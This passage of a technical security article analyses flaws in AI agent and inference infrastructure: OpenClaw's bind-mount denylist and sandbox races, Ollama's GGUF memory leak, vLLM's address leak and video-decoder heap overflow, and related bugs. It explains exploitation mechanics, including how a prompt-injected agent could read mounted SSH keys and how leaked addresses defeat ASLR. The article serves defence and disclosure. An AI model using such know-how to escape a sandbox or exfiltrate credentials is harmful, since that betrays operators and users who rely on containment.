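| `/home/ana` | No | Yes | Accept | Refuse |
| `/home` | No | Yes | Accept | Refuse |
| `/home/ana/project` | No | No | Accept | Accept |

A bind mount includes everything below the directory it names, so a request for `/home` is also a request for every `.ssh` directory inside it. The complete rule is to refuse a mount if, for any blocked path, the two paths are equal or either one contains the other:

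```
requested = the canonical path of the requested directory
for each blocked path, also in canonical form:
    refuse if requested is the same as blocked
    refuse if requested is inside blocked
    refuse if blocked is inside requested
```

The comparison must match whole directory names, as in Anthropic's filesystem server. If the code adds a slash to the directory name before comparing, it must handle the root directory, `/`, separately, because `/` would become `//` and no normal path begins with two slashes.

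OpenClaw originally refused both a mount that "targets" a blocked path and one that "covers" it. Both checks were in *fix(security): harden sandbox docker config validation*, the change that introduced the list in February. One of the change's automated tests expected OpenClaw to refuse a mount of `/var`, because Docker's socket can be at `/var/run/docker.sock`.

By April the expected result had reversed. A test in OpenClaw (2026) called "allows parent mounts that are not blocked" requires a mount of `/var` to succeed, although OpenClaw still refused `/`. The test's name suggests that the developers deliberately stopped blocking parent mounts, but the tests don't explain why. The documentation for version 2026.2.26 states that OpenClaw blocks parent mounts that would expose a listed path, and a later edition, which also covers home directories, repeats this. An operator who relied on that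 statement had no reason to expect OpenClaw to accept `/home`.

The same check had already failed in another way. GCVE's *GHSA-m8v2-6wwh-r4gc* (2026) describes a bypass that used a symbolic link followed by a name that didn't exist yet. The February code resolved the requested path to its canonical form only if it existed, and otherwise used the path as written. Version 2026.2.24 fixed this, and OpenClaw now resolves the existing part of the path before comparing it with the list. Anthropic's filesystem server and Cursor had similar flaws in how they handled paths they could not resolve.

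### A sound container with the wrong contents

The flaw left Docker's own isolation intact. If Ana mounts `/home`, the container still confines its tools to the files inside it, but those files now include her keys. A tool can read the keys with an ordinary request, without a path traversal, deceptive link or memory error. A container protects the files its operator leaves out, so that protection depends on the code that approves the mounts. Cursor's sandbox had a similar weakness because Cursor's own code set the limits that the operating system enforced.

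Cutting off the container's network would not necessarily keep the keys private. The tool returns what it reads to the Gateway, which passes it to the model, and the model may include it in a reply to whoever sent the message. A read-only mount stops a tool from changing the keys but not from reading them.

Nayak told The Hacker News that mounting `/home` exposes every user's SSH keys, AWS credentials and GPG secrets, and that mounting `/var` exposes Docker's socket and, through it, the whole host. Both claims are too broad, because Linux file permissions still apply inside a bind mount and OpenClaw's default container image runs as an ordinary user. A process in that container could usually read only the private keys of the host user with the same numerical ID. On a single-user machine, that may still expose the only user's keys.

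On most current Linux systems, `/var/run` is a link to `/run`, which is outside `/var`. Mounting only `/var` on these systems would give the container the link but not the socket in `/run`. The socket is exposed only on systems that store it under `/var`.

### Denylists and allowlists

OpenClaw's list of blocked paths is a denylist, so any path not on it is allowed. An allowlist permits only the paths on it. The table compares the two for Ana, with a denylist that contains only `.ssh` and an allowlist that contains only `project`.

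| Requested mount | Denylist with the complete rule | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/project` | Accept | Accept |
| `/home/ana/.ssh` | Refuse | Refuse |
| `/home/ana` | Refuse | Refuse |
| `/home/ana/private-notes.txt` | Accept | Refuse |

An allowlist only has to check whether a requested directory is inside an allowed one, because everything in the requested directory is then allowed too. A denylist has to check both whether the requested directory is inside a blocked one and whether it contains one. A programmer who writes a denylist by reversing the answer of an ordinary containment check will therefore fail to block directories that contain blocked ones.

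Even a correct denylist protects only the secrets its author thought of. OpenClaw's list covers the usual locations of several kinds of credentials, but it can't include Ana's private notes or the files of every program that might store a password. The complete rule also makes each new entry more restrictive, because once `.ssh` is on the list, an operator can't mount the home directory that contains it, even for a legitimate reason.

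An allowlist takes more work because the operator has to name every directory the agent needs. It can also be too broad. If Ana allows `/home/ana` to save time, the allowlist will cover her keys as well as her projects. A denylist is therefore useful as a second check, particularly for files that almost no agent should see.

The April version of OpenClaw supported both a blocklist and an allowlist. If an operator set allowed root directories, OpenClaw refused any mount outside them unless the operator explicitly overrode the restriction. ZeptoClaw, a stricter agent, refuses every extra mount until the operator has created an allowlist, and it also applies a list of blocked patterns. Docker Sandboxes, a separate product for running agents, starts with only the current project, and the user must add any other directory deliberately, according to the University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes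 for agentic AI*.

OpenClaw's *Multiple folders for one agent* gives an example of narrow mounts in which the agent gets a read-only directory of reference material and a writable one for drafts. If a stranger's message misleads the agent, the agent can damage the drafts but cannot alter the reference material or see the rest of the disk.

### Could an outside message reach the flaw?

OpenClaw fixed the bind-mount flaw, which has a score of 8.4, in version 2026.6.6, released in June 2026. The same release fixed two other flaws that Nayak had reported, both scored 8.8. They allowed command injection because OpenClaw's filter for commands run on the host had an incomplete list of disallowed inputs.

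According to The Hacker News, Nayak said the flaws could let a WhatsApp message run code on the host, and that an attacker needed no prior access. The maintainers replied that the practical risk depends on how the operator has configured OpenClaw and whether input from less trusted sources can reach the vulnerable code. The article doesn't describe the steps of the attack chain or report how often a model followed such a message.

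The maintainers' reply is largely right about the bind-mount flaw. The flaw can be exploited only if the operator has turned on the sandbox, used Docker, which is the only one of OpenClaw's three sandbox backends that supports these mounts, and configured a mount that contains a blocked path. A message sent to the agent doesn't normally change this configuration. But if the operator has already mounted `/home`, a message may be enough to make the agent read a key. The command injections run on the host, so they could give an attacker control of it without any bind mount.

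An attacker might be able to change the configuration in another way. MITRE (2026) describes CVE-2026-25253, an earlier flaw that let a malicious web page alter OpenClaw's settings after the user clicked a link. A better check on mounts would offer little protection against an attacker who can change any setting, because they could turn the sandbox off. It would help more against an attacker who can influence only the list of mounts.

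The maintainers' reply doesn't excuse the incomplete check, though. According to a comment in the February code, the check was meant to protect against attackers who inject configuration and against "foot-guns", settings with which operators can easily harm themselves. Mounting `/home` without thinking about the keys inside is a clear example of a foot-gun. OpenClaw recommended that anyone who couldn't upgrade at once disable the affected feature or restrict it to trusted operators.

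### Two races in the OpenShell backend

OpenClaw can also run tools through OpenShell, a separate sandbox backend. Two of the four flaws described in Cyera's Claw Chain report of 15 May 2026 were check-to-use races in this backend. CVE-2026-44112 affected writes and CVE-2026-44113 affected reads. The attacker first had to run code in the sandbox, for example through a malicious plugin or a prompt injection. After OpenClaw confirmed that a path was inside the sandbox's mount root (the top directory the sandbox may use), that code could swap in a symbolic link to a location outside it.

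The read flaw could expose credentials and system files. The write flaw could let an attacker change OpenClaw's configuration or install a program that would keep running on the host. A complete denylist would not prevent either, because the path was acceptable when OpenClaw checked it. OpenClaw has to keep the file operation inside the mount root even if the path changes after the check. GitLab's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026) reports that, with the write flaw repaired, writes "stay pinned to the sandbox mount root".

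Both flaws affect versions before 2026.4.22, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw Chain Vulnerabilities Expose Public AI Agent Servers to Attack*. Cyera dates the patches to 23 April. OpenClaw had fixed another race in March, in version 2026.3.11. OSV's *GHSA-xvx8-77m6-gwg6* explains that code in the sandbox could redirect a file as OpenClaw moved it into its final place, but the file remained within the container's view.

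Cyera scores the write flaw 9.6 and the read flaw 7.7. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) lists a second score of 6.3 for each. Corgea's *GHSA-6f72-9gxx-98mj*, a withdrawn duplicate of the write flaw's advisory, gives that flaw 5.3. The lower scores may give more weight to how hard the race is to win and to the foothold the attacker needs first. Cyera reported no attacks using these flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Could Enable Full AI Agent Takeover*.

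## A model file that made Ollama leak its memory

Containment checks and sandboxes limit which files an agent can read, but they don't protect a file's contents after the agent reads it. The harness sends those contents to the inference server, which keeps them in memory for a time. A malformed model file could make Ollama, a popular inference server, copy part of its memory into a new model. An attacker could then have the server send them that model.

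Ollama is open-source software for running language models on a user's own computer. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) reports more than 100 million downloads of it from Docker Hub, a public library of container images. Ollama can also set up and start agents. Its release notes, reproduced in repo1.dso.mil's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0*, mention Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw. The flaw, CVE-2026-7482, affected every version before 0.17.1.

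### What a model file contains

Ollama can build a model from a GGUF file, a common format for language models. Such a file consists mostly of tensors, which are grids of numbers, often with several dimensions, that hold what the model learned in training. The file has three parts:

1. The header gives the version of the format, the number of tensors and some general information, such as the type of number that the file uses.
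2. The list of tensors gives each one's name, dimensions, type of number and offset, which is the position in the file where its data starts.
3. The data section holds the numbers themselves.

A tensor's dimensions and number type determine its size. For example, a 3 × 3 × 3 tensor of 4-byte numbers has 27 numbers and takes up 108 bytes. Whoever makes the file therefore declares how much data each tensor has, but the format doesn't guarantee that the file contains that much data.

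Quantization reduces the precision of a model's numbers so that the model takes up less memory and runs faster. For example, converting 4-byte numbers to 2-byte numbers halves the model's size but permanently loses some decimal places. Ollama quantizes a model when a user creates it from an uploaded GGUF file and asks for a different number type from the file's. Downloading and running a ready-made model doesn't start the conversion.

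### How the conversion read too far

Suppose that an uploaded file declares a tensor with dimensions of 50 × 100, made up of 4-byte numbers, but contains only a tenth of the data:

| | Declared | Present in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 5,000 | 500 |
| Bytes | 20,000 | 2,000 |

A user asks the unrepaired server to convert this model to 2-byte numbers:

1. Ollama checks that the model's name is valid, that the uploaded file exists and that its path contains no path traversal.
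2. It loads the tensor's data into a block on the heap. The file supplies 2,000 bytes, so the block holds 2,000 bytes.
3. It multiplies the declared dimensions and gets 5,000.
4. The conversion starts at the beginning of the block and reads 5,000 numbers. The first 500 are the tensor. The other 4,500 are 18,000 bytes of whatever lies after the block in memory.
5. Ollama writes all 5,000 converted numbers into the new model file. They take up 10,000 bytes, of which 9,000 come from the neighbouring memory.

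This is an out-of-bounds read, the same type of error as Heartbleed. Quantization usually garbles the copied data because it rounds every number, but Cyera found that an attacker could extract it in readable form.

One comparison would have prevented the leak:

```
count = the tensor's declared dimensions, multiplied together
width = the number of bytes in each number
data  = the bytes that the file holds for this tensor

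if count > (length of data) / width: refuse the file    <- missing

convert count numbers, starting at the first byte of data
```

In the example, 2,000 divided by 4 is 500, and 5,000 is greater than 500, so the server would refuse the file. The check uses division because multiplying `count` by `width` could overflow the program's variable, and the result might wrap around to a small number that passes the test. The multiplication in the first line needs its own overflow protection.

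A server can also catch the mismatch earlier, when it reads the list of tensors, by checking that each tensor's data would end before the file does. OSV's *GO-2026-5748* (2026), a copy of the entry in the Go vulnerability database, lists functions from both stages as affected. According to a separate Cyera advisory, the patch compares the number of elements with the actual size of the data before conversion starts.

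### Why Go did not stop the read

Ollama's developers wrote most of the server in Go, a memory-safe language. Go programs usually access a sequence of items through a slice, which records where the data starts and how many items it has. If a program tries to read item 501 of a 500-item slice, Go stops the program instead of letting it read the memory that follows.

Go also has a package called `unsafe`, which lets programmers bypass these guarantees. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), a note from a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, traces the flaw to the package's `unsafe.Slice` function. This function makes a slice from an address and a length, but Go cannot check that the memory at that address is that long. In the example, Ollama would have passed it the declared length of 5,000. Go would still have checked each request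 against the slice's length, but requests for items 501 to 5,000 would have passed because that length was false.

Cyera describes a slightly different route. For some types of number, Ollama passed the data's address and declared count to a conversion function in ggml, a library written mainly in C. C doesn't check array bounds, so the function read as many numbers as the count specified. Both routes relied on the same unchecked count, so checking it once before the conversion blocks both.

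A Go file that uses `unsafe` must import the package by name, so reviewers know where to look, much as they do with the `unsafe` keyword in Rust. They still have to work out where each length came from, which in Ollama was a model file that a stranger could write.

Ollama has had other flaws in which it trusted a length in a GGUF file. OSV's *CVE-2025-66960* (2026) describes one in version 0.12.10, where Ollama trusted a text length read from the file's metadata. NVD's *CVE-2026-65315 Detail* describes a later one, in which Ollama reserved memory according to declared lengths without checking them against how much of the file remained. Both records say a malformed file could crash the server, and neither mentions a leak. A false length can still do harm in ordinary Go code, which is memory-safe, but it usually causes a crash.

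### What the memory could hold

Cyera tested the flaw on a server where three people were chatting with a model. The leaked data included users' messages, the system prompts of other models (the standing instructions an operator gives a model) and environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Operators often put keys for other services in these variables.

An agent adds much more to this memory through the context it sends with each request. If Ana's agent uses Ollama on a shared server, any source file, log or web page the agent reads can end up in that server's heap, even if the file tool checked every path correctly. Cyera warns that engineers often connect Ollama to tools such as Claude Code, and that all tool output then goes to the server. NewMaxx (2026) points out in the security bulletin *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* that people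 who use Claude Code without Ollama were not affected.

Cyera's statement that an attacker could extract the entire heap is better read as an upper limit. Each read covers one continuous stretch of memory that starts at the tensor's data, and the attacker has little control over what lies there. A read that runs into memory the process isn't allowed to use will crash the server. An attacker could repeat the attack and collect different data each time, but this doesn't guarantee a complete copy of the heap.

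The memory can also contain addresses. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that these can help an attacker get around ASLR when exploiting a second flaw, as happened with vLLM.

### How the data could leave the server

The conversion only writes the leaked data to a file on the server's disk. To retrieve it, an attacker could use Ollama's push function to upload the model to a registry they control. A registry is a server that stores models for others to download. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), the standard version of Ollama requires no login to create or push models. Anyone who could connect to the server could therefore carry out the whole attack without an agent, a prompt injection or any action by a user.

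Ollama also lacks authentication on model management. Go's vulnerability database already had a separate entry for this flaw, and pkg.go.dev (2026) lists it among those affecting version 0.16.2. The patch for CVE-2026-7482 corrects the length check but doesn't add a login. NewMaxx therefore advises operators to restrict network access first and then upgrade.

A stranger's model file is less dangerous on a server that only its owner can reach. If Ana downloaded a malformed file and converted it herself, the new model might contain her own prompts and keys, but the file's author would receive them only if she published or shared that model. CERT/CC advises operators who need uploads to accept models only from sources they can verify. Ollama identifies each upload by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A matching hash can show that the file arrived intact, but not that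 it's safe, because an attacker can calculate a correct hash for a malformed file.

### What the figure of 300,000 servers means

Cyera estimates that about 300,000 Ollama servers are exposed on the public internet, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at this number or how many of the servers ran a vulnerable version. The repaired version had been available for more than two months when Cyera published in May 2026, so the figure includes an unknown number of servers that were no longer vulnerable. It also doesn't measure how many servers were attacked.

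News coverage made the estimate sound firmer. The Hacker News wrote that the flaw "likely impacts over 300,000 servers". SecurityWeek's *Critical Bug Could Expose 300,000 Ollama Deployments to Information Theft* attributed the warning to Cyera but described all 300,000 deployments as prone to information theft.

By default, Ollama listens on `127.0.0.1`, which only programs on the same machine can reach. An operator has to change a setting to open it to others, and many do, according to the CVE record. Cyera also claims that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default, but the CVE record and Red Hat both contradict this. The default protects a laptop from strangers on the internet, though a browser or another local program that can send web requests may still reach Ollama.

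### When the fix became a security fix

Cyera reported the flaw to Ollama on 2 February 2026. Ollama acknowledged it and shared a proposed fix on 25 February. NewMaxx dates the release of version 0.17.1 to the same day. HagiCode's *ollama* (2026), a download mirror, dates version 0.17.4 to 27 February, so the fixed version was almost certainly available by then.

The release notes for 0.17.1 list support for another family of models, web search and lower memory use, but no security fix. On 26 February, Cyera had warned Ollama that users would not know the update was urgent unless the release was marked as a security patch, and suggested publishing an advisory through GitHub. Ollama had asked Cyera to obtain a CVE number itself.

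Cyera applied to MITRE for a CVE number on 2 March and still had none on 26 April. It then approached Echo, another organisation authorised to assign them, and received a number two days later. Cyera gives 1 May as the record's publication date, while OSV gives 4 May. The first clear public notice that 0.17.1 fixed a vulnerability therefore came at least 65 days after the release. As with Unstructured's fix, the public code change could have shown attackers the flaw before most administrators knew they needed to upgrade.

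### Two CVE numbers and three descriptions

CERT/CC had published its note on CVE-2026-5757 on 22 April, before Cyera's record appeared. Jeremy Brown found the vulnerability with the help of AI. CERT/CC notified Ollama on 9 February, a week after Cyera's report, but received no statement and wrote that no patch was available.

The two CVE numbers probably refer to the same flaw. In both reports, a false element count makes the quantization code copy heap memory into a new model, which an attacker can then push to another server. CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026) lists version 0.13.5 as affected, which is within the range for CVE-2026-7482. CERT/CC recommends the check that Cyera says the patch contains. If the flaws are the same, a fix had been available for eight weeks when CERT/CC wrote that there was none.

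Nobody has confirmed this, however. CERT/CC also warns of out-of-bounds writes and a possible compromise of the whole system, although the mechanism it describes only reads outside the block and writes the result to a file. The CVE record lists use-after-free among the weaknesses but not where it occurs. NewMaxx found no public statement on whether 0.17.1 fixes the flaw Brown found, and the machine-readable version of CERT/CC's advisory, whose only revision dates from 22 April, lists no patch. *CVE-2026-5757 ollama* (Sharma, 2026), a bug report for Fedora Linux, was still open in August with no fixed version listed. Upgrading is still the best available step, but administrators can't treat the second CVE as closed.

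The records also differ on the damage and its severity:

| Record | Damage described | Score | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-7482 | Memory leak | 9.1 (CVSS 3.1) or 8.8 (CVSS 4.0) | 0.17.1 |
| CVE-2026-5757 | Memory leak, possibly further compromise | 7.5 (CVSS 3.1) | None listed |
| GO-2026-5748 | Crash | None | 0.17.1 |

The scores of 9.1 and 8.8 differ because they come from different versions of the scale. Under both versions, the assessors made the same assumptions about the flaw, that it is easy to attack over a network without a login and that an attack causes a high loss of confidentiality and availability. A score of 9.1 falls in the Critical band and 8.8 in the High band, but one copy of the advisory from Cyera gives 9.1 in its heading and 8.8 further down, and labels both "Critical". SecurityWeek gives a third score, 9.3.

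The 7.5 score for CVE-2026-5757 is lower because it covers only the leak. Adding a high loss of availability, with the other ratings unchanged, would raise the score to 9.1. Red Hat appears undecided about how severe the loss of availability is, since its written statement on CVE-2026-7482 describes it as limited but its score rates it as high.

The Go database, by contrast, lists only a crash. A crash is possible, but an administrator who read only that entry might restart the server and miss the more serious risk that someone could have taken its keys.

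CISA recorded no exploitation of CVE-2026-5757 on 26 June 2026, the day its record appeared. NewMaxx found no confirmed attacks using CVE-2026-7482 by 10 May, but warns that an attack can succeed without crashing the server or leaving an error in its logs. Network records may hold the best evidence of an attack, in the form of a push to an unfamiliar address. If strangers could reach a server while it ran a version before 0.17.1, both Cyera and NewMaxx advise replacing every key that was in its environment variables.

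## Video decoding in vLLM: a leaked address and a heap overflow

A flaw in vLLM, another open-source inference server, leaked only a memory address, whereas the Ollama flaw could leak whole conversations. But an attacker could use this address with a second bug, in a video decoder, to take control of the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) covers both bugs under one number, with a severity score of 9.8 (Critical).

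### From a video link to a C decoder

vLLM's developers wrote most of it in Python, a memory-safe language. Some of the models it serves accept video. Suppose that Ana's agent finds a demonstration video on a web page and asks such a model to describe it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026), which reproduces the vLLM project's own advisory, traces the route the video takes:

1. The harness sends vLLM a request that contains the video's web address.
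2. vLLM downloads the video and holds it in memory as raw bytes.
3. vLLM passes the bytes to OpenCV, a library for working with images and video.
4. OpenCV passes them to FFmpeg, a collection of audio and video decoders written mainly in C.
5. FFmpeg works out the video's format and runs the matching decoder. If the frames are JPEG2000 images, it runs its JPEG2000 decoder.

Python's protections end at step 3, but the decoder still runs with all of vLLM's permissions.

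Installing vLLM also installs OpenCV as a Python package, and that package contains a compiled copy of FFmpeg, so an operator may never have heard of this decoder. Red Hat, which sells products built on vLLM, had to deal with FFmpeg deliberately because it compiles its own packages. Its work ticket, *Build OpenCV with ffmpeg support*, explains that vLLM had replaced its previous video library, decord, with OpenCV.

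A video's format determines which decoder runs, so the file's creator, not the operator, chooses the decoder. Even if a company expects only ordinary phone videos, a stranger can send it a file that starts the JPEG2000 decoder.

vLLM's documentation lists a second option for decoding video, a Python package called PyAV. According to NVIDIA's *Additional Media Decoders*, a guide to the company's own software for running inference servers, that package also includes its own copy of FFmpeg. Switching to it would therefore exchange one hidden copy for another.

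### The error message

The address leaked through vLLM's handling of images, not video. vLLM used PIL, a common Python image library, to open the images that clients sent. If PIL couldn't recognise an image, it raised an error containing Python's text description of the object that held the image's bytes. That description included the object's memory address, as Python's descriptions often do, and vLLM returned the full error message to the client.

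Such a message helps developers find bugs. The address in it discloses nothing about other users, but it shows where part of the heap is, which is useful to an attacker who has a memory error to exploit. Anyone could obtain the address by sending vLLM a file that wasn't a valid image.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* attributes the leak to a crafted video link. The advisory describes two separate requests. The first sends an invalid image that reveals the address, and the second sends a video that triggers the overflow.

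### How the decoder reserved too little memory

Video formats commonly store a picture as three grids of numbers called planes, one for brightness and two for colour. People see brightness in finer detail than colour, so a format can save space by storing the colour planes at half the width and half the height. The advisory gives the sizes for a picture of 150 × 64 pixels with one byte per number:

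| Plane | Dimensions | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 150 × 64 | 9,600 bytes |
| First colour | 75 × 32 | 2,400 bytes |
| Second colour | 75 × 32 | 2,400 bytes |

A JPEG2000 file can also state which of its channels holds which kind of data. This is a legitimate feature, since programs may store the channels in different orders. The decoder went wrong because it used the original order for one task and the new order for another:

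1. It worked out the size of each plane from the order in which the channels appeared in the file.
2. It reserved memory for the planes according to those sizes.
3. It decoded the picture and applied the file's reassignment when it wrote out each channel.

If the file assigned the full-size brightness data to a colour plane, the decoder wrote 9,600 bytes into a block of 2,400. The remaining 7,200 bytes overwrote whatever came next on the heap. The excess is always three quarters of the picture's brightness data, so a larger picture produces a larger overflow. The decoder sized each block correctly for its plane but then wrote a different plane's data into it, so this flaw didn't depend on a false length, as the Ollama flaw did.

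As in other heap overflows, an attacker can run code by overwriting a function pointer. The data next to the plane in memory depends on how the software was built and how the allocator has arranged the heap.

### From 4 billion guesses to 8

To redirect the program, the attacker needs the address of suitable code, which ASLR is meant to hide. The leaked address belongs to data on the heap, but the heap lies at a roughly predictable distance from a library that contains useful code. The advisory estimates that the leak reduces the number of guesses for the library's address from about 4 billion to about 8.

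Security researchers usually measure such uncertainty in bits. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities, so *n* bits allow 2ⁿ of them. Since 2³² is about 4.3 billion and 2³ is 8, the figures convert as follows:

| | Possible positions | Bits | Chance that one guess is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the leak | About 4 billion | 32 | About 1 in 4 billion |
| With the leak | About 8 | 3 | 1 in 8 |

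The error message therefore removed 29 of the 32 bits of uncertainty. A wrong guess usually sends the program to a meaningless address and crashes it. If nobody restarts the server, the attacker gets one attempt, which succeeds 12.5% of the time with the leak and almost never without it.

Many operators configure servers to restart automatically after a crash. The restarted program normally gets a new random layout, so the attacker can't rule out the failed guess but can send another invalid image to leak a new address. Each attempt has a 1 in 8 chance of success. On average the attacker needs eight attempts, and the chance of success within eight is about 66%. If a restart took one minute, the attack would take about eight minutes on average, compared with about 8,000 years without the leak.

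Even with the leaked address, most single attempts would still fail, so Orca Security, a cloud security company, goes too far when it writes that the leak turns a probabilistic attack into a deterministic one. The estimate of eight covers only the address, and the advisory doesn't report how often the overflow hits its intended target. An average of seven crashes before a success would also give an attentive operator some warning.

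### Which servers an attacker could reach

The flaw affects only servers that run a video model on vLLM version 0.8.3 or later, before 0.14.1. A text-only server never passes the attacker's bytes to the decoder.

A standard vLLM installation requires no login. An operator can require an API key, a secret that each client includes with its requests, but according to the advisory this doesn't stop the attack. vLLM accepts different kinds of request at different web addresses, called routes, and one route processed a request's contents before checking the key. Orca Security still suggests a key as a partial barrier and advises operators to keep the server off untrusted networks. Red Hat lists no workaround that meets its standards for ease of use and stability.

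An attacker who can send requests directly to the server receives the error message containing the leaked address. If a stranger only posts a video for Ana's agent to find, that message goes to her harness instead. The video could still crash the server, but to take control, the stranger would have to guess among all 4 billion positions, unless the agent passed on an error message from the same run of the server.

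OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* reports more than 3 million vLLM downloads a month. Automated systems often download the same package many times, and many vLLM servers don't run a video model, so the download count doesn't show that millions of servers are at risk.

### Fixes in each layer

The decoder was fixed first. Niedermayer (2025), in *[PATCH] fix j2k cdef out of array (PR #20131)*, changed FFmpeg to apply the reassignment when it determines the picture's layout, so that the planes it reserves match the data it will write. The repaired decoder also rejects files with an unexpected set of channels. Niedermayer submitted the change on 6 August 2025 and credited Andy Nguyen of Google with finding the bug.

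The decoder bug has its own identifier, CVE-2025-9951. MITRE's *Remote code execution via Heap Buffer Overflow in FFmpeg JPEG2000* (9 September 2025) lists FFmpeg versions before 8.0 as affected. CISA noted the next day that a proof of concept existed. vLLM published its advisory almost five months later, on 2 February 2026.

vLLM 0.14.1 addressed both halves of the attack. It removes memory addresses from error messages before returning them, and according to OX Security it also moved to a repaired release of OpenCV. Neither OX Security nor the advisory gives the version of FFmpeg inside that release.

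The advisory is also unclear about where the overflow was. It names both FFmpeg and libopenjp2, a separate JPEG2000 library, but Red Hat says the attack depends on CVE-2025-9951, which is in FFmpeg's own decoder. Red Hat's account fits better, because Niedermayer's change fixes exactly the error the advisory describes. An administrator who updated only libopenjp2 would probably have remained exposed.

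Products that contain vLLM needed their own updates. NVD's change history shows that Red Hat added three security notices on 29 June 2026, nearly five months after vLLM's advisory. The Ohio Supercomputer Center, which provides a shared installation of vLLM, told its users to stop using versions before 0.14.1.

The fix for the error messages was incomplete. vLLM's developers had written a function that removes addresses and called it in the error-handling code for the existing routes. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* (2026), in January 2026, six days after the first part of the fix, the developers added new routes that caught errors separately and returned the error text without removing addresses. They added more such code in March and May. The researcher Kai Aizen found that an invalid image could again reveal an address, a leak now listed as CVE-2026-54236.

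The second leak scores only 5.3 (Medium) because an address alone doesn't let an attacker run code, though it would help them exploit any other memory error in the server. OSV lists 0.23.0 as the last affected version. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54236* (2026) links to the fix, but in July the page still listed no available solution. Aizen suggests filtering every outgoing error at a single point, so that developers don't have to remember to call the function each time they add a route.

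No source confirms an attack on a real server. As of 3 February 2026, CISA had recorded no exploitation of the vLLM flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), and Orca Security knew of none when the flaw was disclosed. Both assessments are early, and CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack. The advisory contains enough detail for a skilled person to reproduce it.

### A tensor as a hostile file

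vLLM had an earlier memory error that needed no media file. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) describes it as an out-of-bounds write in versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.11.1. The dangerous input was a tensor, the same kind of grid of numbers that makes up a model.

Before a language model processes text, it converts each piece into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that piece. vLLM's Completions API let clients send embeddings instead of text, and loaded them with PyTorch, a library for calculations on tensors, without checking them well enough.

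PyTorch can store a tensor in sparse form, which saves space when most of the numbers are zero. A sparse tensor lists only the other numbers and the position of each. To use it, vLLM had PyTorch convert it to the ordinary, dense form, in which every position has a place in memory. For a grid of 3 rows and 4 columns, PyTorch reserves 12 places, numbered from 0 to 11. It then calculates where each listed number goes:

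```
place = row × 4 + column

row 1, column 2:  place 6    inside the grid
row 7, column 0:  place 28   outside the grid
```

Whoever writes the tensor can list a number for row 7, even though the grid has no such row. If PyTorch doesn't check the position, it writes the number to memory beyond the grid, as ZeroPath's *vLLM CVE-2025-62164* explains. The attacker can then influence both where the program writes and what it writes. In the JPEG2000 overflow, by contrast, the excess data always starts immediately after the plane.

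PyTorch had a check for such positions, but version 2.8.0 turned it off by default. vLLM adopted that version in 0.10.2, the first affected version. The upgrade apparently removed a protection that vLLM relied on but had never explicitly enabled.

A tensor in a request has no file name or extension, so a filter on uploaded files wouldn't catch it. It still works like the malformed model file in Ollama, because in both cases the program used numbers describing the layout of other data without checking them.

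GitLab scores the flaw 8.8, assuming the attacker already has limited access. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* says the vulnerable route requires no login, which matches vLLM's default setup. Assuming no prior access would raise the score to 9.8. As of 24 November 2025, four days after GitLab's date for the advisory, CISA had recorded no exploitation, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025).

### What a list of Python packages leaves out

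A simple vulnerability scanner looks up the names and versions of installed Python packages in a database. On a vLLM server in late 2025, it would have found vLLM and OpenCV but not FFmpeg, the software listed in the record for the decoder bug. The scanner would therefore have missed the bug until vLLM published its own advisory.

Updating the operating system doesn't solve this, because OpenCV includes its own copy of FFmpeg, separate from the system's. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists a repaired FFmpeg for Ubuntu 24.04. Installing it would fix programs that use the system's copy, but vLLM would still use OpenCV's.

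If OpenCV were built against the system's copy of FFmpeg, it would receive the system's FFmpeg updates, but those may not include a fix. Ubuntu declined to fix the decoder in version 22.04 and two older releases because the change was "too intrusive" to adapt to their older code. Debian's *CVE-2025-9951* lists the FFmpeg packages in three Debian releases as vulnerable.

A scanner that examines the files inside each package is more likely to find the decoder, but only if it runs after all packages are installed. NVIDIA scans its container images for media components when it builds them, and warns that the scan doesn't cover packages users add later. It advises users to install extra decoders while building an image, so that they can review and scan what they will run.

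Removing decoders is often simpler than tracking them. NVIDIA's container images include a build of FFmpeg that supports only two video formats, and the graphics processor decodes other common formats. Unstructured's *feat*, a change to the container image for the document library discussed earlier, replaces OpenCV with a version compiled without FFmpeg. The library uses OpenCV to help read text in pictures of documents, which doesn't require video decoding. Unstructured says the replacement removed 14 known FFmpeg vulnerabilities from the image.

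A server that must accept video needs at least one decoder, but its operator can limit the supported formats and run the remaining decoders in isolation.

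## Use-after-free in llama.cpp and in the Bun runtime

A use-after-free occurs when a program uses a memory address after releasing the memory there, whereas the flaws in Ollama and vLLM came from wrong sizes and positions. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, had a use-after-free in a server that lets one computer do calculations for another. Bun, the language runtime that Claude Code runs on, had many of these bugs, and in May 2026 its developers translated it into Rust, largely to prevent more of them.

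### A stored computation that outlived its data

llama.cpp is open-source software written mostly in C and C++. eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34* lists Ollama, LM Studio, Jan and GPT4All among the products that use it. Some models are too large for one machine, so llama.cpp includes an RPC server, which offers a machine's processors to other computers. RPC stands for remote procedure call, a request from one program for another to do some work.

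The client describes the work as a computation graph, which is a list of operations on tensors, such as multiplying one by another. The graph refers to buffers, blocks of memory on the server that the client has already reserved and filled with the tensors' data. A model repeats much the same calculation for each new piece of text, so the server can store a graph and run it again when the client asks.

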